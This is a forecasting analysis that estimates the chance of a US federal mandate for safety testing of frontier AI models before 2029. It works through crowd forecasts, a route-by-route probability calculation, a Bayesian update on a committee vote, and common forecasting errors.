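Early forecasts of federal AI legislation have been too high. In January 2025, the 25 people who had answered Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave a 65% chance of a bill passing before 2026. The forecast fell to 5% by August and 1% by October. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's similar question, which resolved No, the crowd forecast was already about 4% in May and ended at 1%.

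The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, where Yes is 1 and No is 0, so lower is better. If No was also the right answer on Metaculus, the January forecast scored 0.65², or 0.42. RAND's May forecast scored 0.0016. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

A crowd's last forecast before a question resolves is much less informative than its first. Robinhood's *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025* (2025) showed a price of one cent in December 2025, when Congress had almost no time left. *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) was at 99% when it resolved Yes in July 2024, but the EU had already adopted the law. Neither figure is evidence that the crowd could forecast accurately two years ahead.

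The pattern of 2025 seems to be repeating. The Kalshi price nearly halved between March and June 2026, and no frontier AI law had passed by early December. In March, Manifold traders gave a 24% chance that Congress would preempt state AI laws by 3 January 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

This is only weak evidence of a bias. If the true chance of an AI law had been 30% in each year, there would have been a 49% chance of Congress passing none in either year. Republicans also controlled both chambers throughout, which makes these results a poorer guide to 2027.

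One long-range forecast may eventually prove wrong in the same way. In October 2025, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2023) stood at 10% for a law before 2026 and at 85% in the version with a 2030 deadline. For both to be right, a law that had not passed by the end of 2025 would need about a 36% chance of passing in each of the next four years. People often find it easy to believe that Congress will act eventually, without saying in which year.

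### Long horizons and AI forecasters

Most forecasting research covers questions that close within a year or so. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a study of 284 experts over about two decades, found that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Tetlock's later tournaments identified people who did much better, but mainly on short-term questions.

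*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) found that prices were fairly accurate close to the deadline but too near 50% further ahead. If the same is true of Metaculus, a 35% forecast for 2029 is more likely to be too high than too low. In early 2026, the crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Before 1 January 2029, will either the U.S. or UK enact* gave about a 20% chance of tax incentives for companies whose AI models pass a security audit. That may be too high for the same reason, as the main frontier AI bills contain no such incentives.

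AI systems may soon provide better forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. They have been weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a mandate would be if Congress offered preemption in return. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse at these about a year ago, and the experts Alexander spoke to still ranked them below the best humans.

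Both people and AI systems have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, that year. If forecasters are making the same mistake again, their forecasts of a mandate could be too low, because faster progress could bring more incidents and more pressure for a law.

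Good AI forecasters may not correct the thin markets either. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes bot owners who report large profits on Kalshi and Polymarket, but there is little to win in a market where people have traded only $7,100. The bots that do take part may not be the best. In May 2026, one on Manifold raised its estimate for the contest question from 12% to 45% over 48 days, largely because the White House was considering an order on vetting models. The order Trump signed was voluntary, and by late July the much larger Metaculus crowd was at 21%.

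### How much weight a crowd figure deserves

The Metaculus figure of 35% needs adjusting because "safety checks" probably includes some measures that the model question leaves out, such as a duty to assess risks on paper. If two-thirds of the measures that would count on Metaculus would also meet the model question, 35% becomes 23%. The election and the incidents since June are reasons to raise that estimate, but distant forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, which is a reason to lower it. About 25% seems fair.

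Someone who has read the bills and counted the votes should perhaps give that 25% figure a quarter of the weight in their forecast. If their own estimate were 10%, the combined forecast would be 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 25%, or about 14%. Someone who hasn't done that work would do better to use the 25% unchanged.

The crowd forecast would deserve more weight, perhaps half, if a few hundred people updated their forecasts after the new committees published their bills. Adding more platforms helps less than adding independent forecasts would, because their users read the same news and can see each other's numbers. The two Manifold markets at 69% and 82% should get no weight.

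## Working out a probability, with a full example

The answer to the model question can become Yes before 20 January 2029 in three ways. Congress can enact a statute that requires testing (S), the president can sign an order that itself imposes the duty (E), or an agency can issue a final rule (R). One is enough. If the three were independent, the chance of getting at least one would be:

1 − (1 − S)(1 − E)(1 − R)

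Each bracket is the chance that one route fails. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that all three fail. If at least one route succeeds, there is a mandate.

But the three aren't independent. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals for a week would push Congress, Trump and the Commerce Department in the same direction. We can allow for this by imagining two futures, one with a major AI incident and one without, applying the formula to each, and averaging the results, weighted by how likely each future is.

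### A made-up illustration

Suppose a forecaster gives a major incident a 30% chance and chooses these numbers.

| | Major incident | No major incident |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 30% | 70% |
| Statute (S) | 40% | 12% |
| Order (E) | 25% | 8% |
| Agency rule (R) | 5% | 2% |
| At least one | 57% | 21% |

With an incident, the chance is 1 − 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.95, or 57%. Without one, it is 1 − 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.98, or 21%. The weighted average is 0.3 × 57% + 0.7 × 21%, or about 32%.

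If the forecaster had put the average values of S, E and R into the formula, without separating futures with an incident from those without one, the answer would have been 33%. That is one point too high, because the routes tend to succeed in the same futures and one mandate is enough for a Yes. The larger benefit of separating the two futures is that the forecaster already has a new probability ready if an incident happens.

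### The chance of a statute

The illustration used invented inputs, which this calculation replaces with estimates based on the evidence. The votes and the veto suggest a 32% chance of some binding frontier AI law before Trump leaves office, and the bills suggest a 45% chance that such a law would require testing. Multiplying them gives 14.4% for S. The same figure can be broken into the steps a bill has to go through.

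| Step | Chance if the earlier steps have happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A binding frontier safety bill reaches a Senate vote, alone or inside a larger bill | 65% | Democrats will control the floor and have promised a bill |
| The bill requires testing | 48% | Cantwell and Klobuchar want it, but safety plans are an easier compromise |
| It gets 60 votes, and the House passes it too | 66% | Leaders usually settle the main disputes before a vote |
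| It becomes law | 70% | It already has Republican votes and may displace some state laws |

Two recent articles give some support for the 65%. Lori Trahan argued that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver AI rules, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, urged his own party to answer voters' worries with safeguards. Both articles are from a series on the next presidential election, listed in Hashim and colleagues' newsletter. Neither writer is in the Senate, though, and a politician risks much less by writing an article than by voting.

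#### How cautious guesses go wrong

Someone who filled in the table quickly might choose lower numbers. They might put a Senate vote at 50%, because Congress is slow, and the chance that the bill requires testing at 35%, because most current proposals don't clearly require it. They might put 60 votes at 30%, since Josh Hawley is the only Republican senator who clearly supports mandatory testing, and Trump's signature at 40%, since he calls AI danger a hoax. Each guess looks reasonable, but multiplied together they give 2%, about a seventh of the figure above.

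The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and put Trump's chance at 2%. Trump went on to win the nomination. Six 50% chances multiplied together come to 1 in 64, or a little under 2%.

*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes a list by Yudkowsky in which the main error is to estimate each stage from today's position instead of assuming that every earlier stage has succeeded. A 40% chance that Trump signs is a fair guess for a testing bill picked at random in December 2026, but a bill that reached the last step of the table would be a different bill in a different political situation. At least four Republican senators would have voted for it, Ted Cruz would probably have obtained some preemption,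 and the largest developers would probably have decided they could live with the tests.

Correct probabilities can therefore look overconfident. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention, although few cautious people would have given 90% to anything about that campaign.

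Multiplication is still useful because people also make the opposite mistake. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes a 1974 finding that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. Four steps at 65% each give only 18%, which is lower than most people would guess. A long list of alternatives can also mislead. Ten imaginary routes to a mandate at 5% each would give a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, even if nobody could describe half of them in detail.

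The best protection is to estimate the same probability another way. The history of comparable laws suggested about a 10% to 25% chance of a testing statute in the next Congress. The 14% estimate is within that range, and the 2% estimate is far below it.

### The chance of an order or a rule

There is about a 6% chance that Trump requires testing without Congress in a way that counts toward this question. He could use an executive order, which is faster, or a rule under export law, which is easier to defend in court, so an even split of 3% each seems reasonable.

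*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives a reason for a higher figure. It argues that a workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark that can measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that the June order built one.

Officials have also done far more than invite companies to cooperate. In June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch in July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which is critical of Trump, concludes that the scheme is "voluntary" in name only.

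This can just as well support a lower figure. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. An administration that can delay a launch with a phone call has less need for an order, and a written rule would limit its freedom to treat companies differently. Trump would also have to sign an order that contradicts his repeated statements against regulation.

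A permit requirement could also fail in court. Just Security argues that courts would immediately block one without a plausible basis in a statute. The 6% estimate already includes that risk.

R should also include the chance that Congress passes a law like the FRONTIER Act that doesn't itself require testing but lets an agency set minimum requirements for safety plans, and that the agency then requires tests. A frontier AI law has about a 14% chance of passing by the end of 2027, early enough for such a rule. If one passes, there is a 55% chance that it doesn't require testing. Perhaps half of those laws would give an agency this power, and there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that a Trump appointee would use it to require tests. Multiplying these gives about 1%, which raises R to 4%.

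### The estimate

The remaining input is the chance of a major incident before the end of 2028, estimated earlier at 25%. Such an incident would roughly double the chance of a mandate.

The increase should differ by route. A president can sign an order within days of a disaster, so E triples in the table below, from 2% to 6%. S doesn't quite double, because a law passed after an incident might not deal with testing.

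| | No major incident | Major incident | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 75% | 25% | |
| Statute (S) | 12% | 22% | 14.5% |
| Order (E) | 2% | 6% | 3% |
| Agency rule (R) | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| At least one | 16% | 32% | 20% |

The formula gives 1 − 0.88 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 16%, without an incident and 1 − 0.78 × 0.94 × 0.93, or 32%, with one. The weighted average is 20%. Giving a quarter of the weight to the adjusted crowd forecast of 25% raises it to about 21%. That figure is this report's judgement, and someone else could reasonably arrive at 15% or 30% from the same evidence.

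Most disagreement would come from two inputs, the 45% chance that both chambers pass a frontier bill and the 45% chance that a frontier law would require testing. Before the crowd adjustment, changing either one to 30% lowers the result from 20% to 16%, and changing either to 60% raises it to 25%. Changing both to 30% gives 13%, and changing both to 60% gives 31%. Doubling the chance of an executive order adds less than three points. Following the Senate Commerce Committee will therefore improve the forecast more than following Trump's remarks about AI, unless he is talking about a particular bill.

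The timing of an incident also matters. An incident in the spring of 2027 might much more than double the chance of a mandate, because it would come before the new committees had finished their bills and before the next defence bill. If it happened in December 2028, there would probably be time only for an order.

### Other definitions and deadlines

The definition changes the probability far more than the choice between the two January deadlines.

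| Definition | Before 1 January 2029 | Before 20 January 2029 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: testing duty in force under a statute or regulation | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Model question: testing duty adopted | 20% | 21% | 39% |
| Broad: any binding safety duty adopted | 40% | 42% | 64% |

The strict figures are low because the bills include a delay before they take effect. A law passed in 2028 would almost certainly not be in force by January 2029, so this calculation counts only laws passed by the end of 2027. There is a 14% chance that a frontier AI law passes by then, and a 45% chance that such a law would require testing, which gives about 6%. Perhaps a third of those laws would take effect by January 2029, which leaves about 2%. The chance of a regulation under existing law adds about two percentage points.

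About five of those six points should correspond to requirements in force by the end of 2029. Laws passed in 2028 might add two more, since only about a quarter of them would take effect within a year. The other four points are for regulations under existing law and anything the new administration finishes quickly.

The estimate for the broad definition starts with the 32% chance of any binding frontier law. An order or rule that imposes some safety duty without a new statute has perhaps a 15% chance, compared with 6% for one that requires testing. Biden has already shown that a president can require reports under the Defense Production Act, and the head of the Commerce Department's export bureau expects more rules on frontier releases. The chance of getting at least one of the two, a new law or such an order or rule, is 1 − 0.68 × 0.85, or 42%.

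The last column depends mostly on the 2028 election. For the model question, suppose that no testing duty exists when the new president takes office. A Democrat might have a 25% chance of imposing one without Congress in 2029 and a 15% chance of signing a testing statute, which gives a 36% chance of at least one. For a Republican, the chances might be 5% and 5%, which gives about 10%. If each party is equally likely to win, the average is 23%. Including the 21% chance that a duty already exists when the president takes office, the total is 21% + 0.79 × 23%, or the 39% in the table. That total would be about 50% if a Democrat won and 29% if a Republican did.

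The extra months raise the probability even more under the broad definition, because a new president could restore Biden's reporting duty in the first week. If no safety duty exists by 2029, the chance of a new one that year might be 60% under a Democrat and 17% under a Republican. A Republican might be less hostile to the idea than Trump. A poll in the series that Hashim and colleagues list found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown, and that could influence candidates of both parties.

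### Updating on a committee vote

Suppose that by the end of 2027 a Senate committee approves a bill that requires testing, with at least two Republicans voting for it. This would most likely happen in Maria Cantwell's Commerce Committee. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out her six principles, which are meant to guide both legislation and action by the executive branch.

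To decide how far such a vote should move the forecast, a forecaster needs to estimate how likely the vote is if a mandate is coming and how likely it is otherwise. If a mandate is coming, 60% is a reasonable figure, since it could also come without a committee vote like this, through an addition to the defence bill late in 2028 or an order signed by Trump. If no mandate is coming, the figure is perhaps 20%, since committees approve many bills that go nowhere, as they did with privacy in 2022 and rail safety in 2023.

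A 21% probability means that a mandate arrives in 210 of 1,000 imagined versions of the next two years. The committee vote happens in 126 of those 210, and in 158 of the 790 versions without a mandate. That makes 284 versions with the vote, of which 126 end in a mandate, so the new probability is 126/284, or 44%.

If the year ends without such a vote, 84 of the 716 remaining futures include a mandate, and the probability falls to 12%. The vote has only a 28% chance of happening, so the estimate is more likely to fall slightly than to rise. A forecaster who expects the estimate to rise on average should raise it now.

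The size of the update depends on the ratio between the two estimates, which here is three to one. A vote along party lines would be much weaker evidence, because Democrats will have the majority on every committee and could approve a testing bill by themselves even if it had no chance on the floor. If such a vote happened in 30% of the futures with a mandate and 25% of those without, the forecast would rise only from 21% to 24%.

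### Signs to watch

The sizes in the table are rough, and each assumes that nothing else has changed.

| Sign | When | The 21% becomes about |
|---|---|---|
| The signers of the White House accord miss its deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | 22% |
| The White House task force recommends mandatory testing | February 2027 | 45% |
| The task force recommends another voluntary scheme | February 2027 | 20% |
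| Congress adds a power to require AI testing to the Defense Production Act | At its next renewal | 26% |
| Cantwell's bill requires tests before release | First half of 2027 | 25% |
| Three more Republican senators sponsor a bill that requires testing | Any time | 33% |
| A Senate committee approves a testing bill with at least two Republican votes | By the end of 2027 | 44% |
| Trump formally threatens to veto a testing bill | Any time | 14% |
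| A leading developer refuses to let CAISI test a model | Any time | 26% |
| A major AI incident happens in the United States | Any time before late 2028 | 33% |
| The final text of the defence bill requires testing | December 2027 or December 2028 | 90% |
| No frontier AI law passes in 2027 | 31 December 2027 | 14% |
| An agency proposes a rule that requires testing | Before spring 2028 | 45% |

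Some of these overlap. If 2027 ends with neither a frontier law nor a bipartisan committee vote, a forecaster shouldn't lower the estimate by the full amount for each, because both mostly mean that the Senate did little. An estimate of about 9% or 10% would be fair.

The accord's deadlines are the earliest events to watch, but the least useful for forecasting. By 31 December, each of the six companies is due to form an internal team to monitor model safety, announce a roadmap for its technical controls, and hire an auditor. But as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it has checked a model. Missed deadlines would help supporters of a law argue that promises don't work, though the administration could set new dates.

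Three more Republican sponsors, together with Hawley, would give Democrats the four votes they need. The estimate for that case is only 33% because some Democrats may vote against the bill, sponsors sometimes support one version of a bill and oppose the next, and the bill would still need Trump's signature.

### Common mistakes

#### Treating introduction as progress

Dozens of AI bills were before Congress by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). They will all expire on 3 January, and many will be reintroduced within weeks. A long list of bills in January should hardly move the forecast, because sponsors would reintroduce their bills whether or not a mandate was coming, which puts the likelihood ratio close to one to one. It is still worth checking the bills for new Republican sponsors and for changes to the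 text, since a sponsor may have quietly added or dropped a testing duty.

#### Reacting to headlines

The Senate talks of September 2026 would have misled anyone who followed them day by day. On 10 September senators were ready to introduce a bipartisan safety bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far the bill should go. On 15 September Solender described a rare bipartisan moment. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce anything before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

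These stories may all have been accurate, but talks on most difficult bills gain momentum and stall several times, including talks on bills that eventually pass. A forecaster who added ten points on 10 September and removed them on 29 September returned to the original forecast after 19 days with a worse one. It is better to decide in advance which events justify an update, as in the table above, and to ignore reports that a bill "may" or "could" appear soon. Several outlets often repeat one anonymous source, so five stories can be one piece of evidence.

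Bad news can mislead in the same way. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, around the start of October. Warner presumably asked to pass the bill without a recorded vote, and a single objection is enough to stop such a request. The objection showed only that at least one of 100 senators was opposed, which nobody doubted, so it was very weak evidence about whether a bill could get 60 votes.

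#### Forgetting to check for a testing duty

Reports about AI bills often use words that suggest testing. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) described a bill that would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities. Such a bill doesn't have to require testing. Only three of the 11 main proposals compared earlier would clearly require testing or approval before release.

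Someone who made this mistake and used the 32% chance of any frontier law as S, with everything else unchanged, would get 37% instead of 20%.
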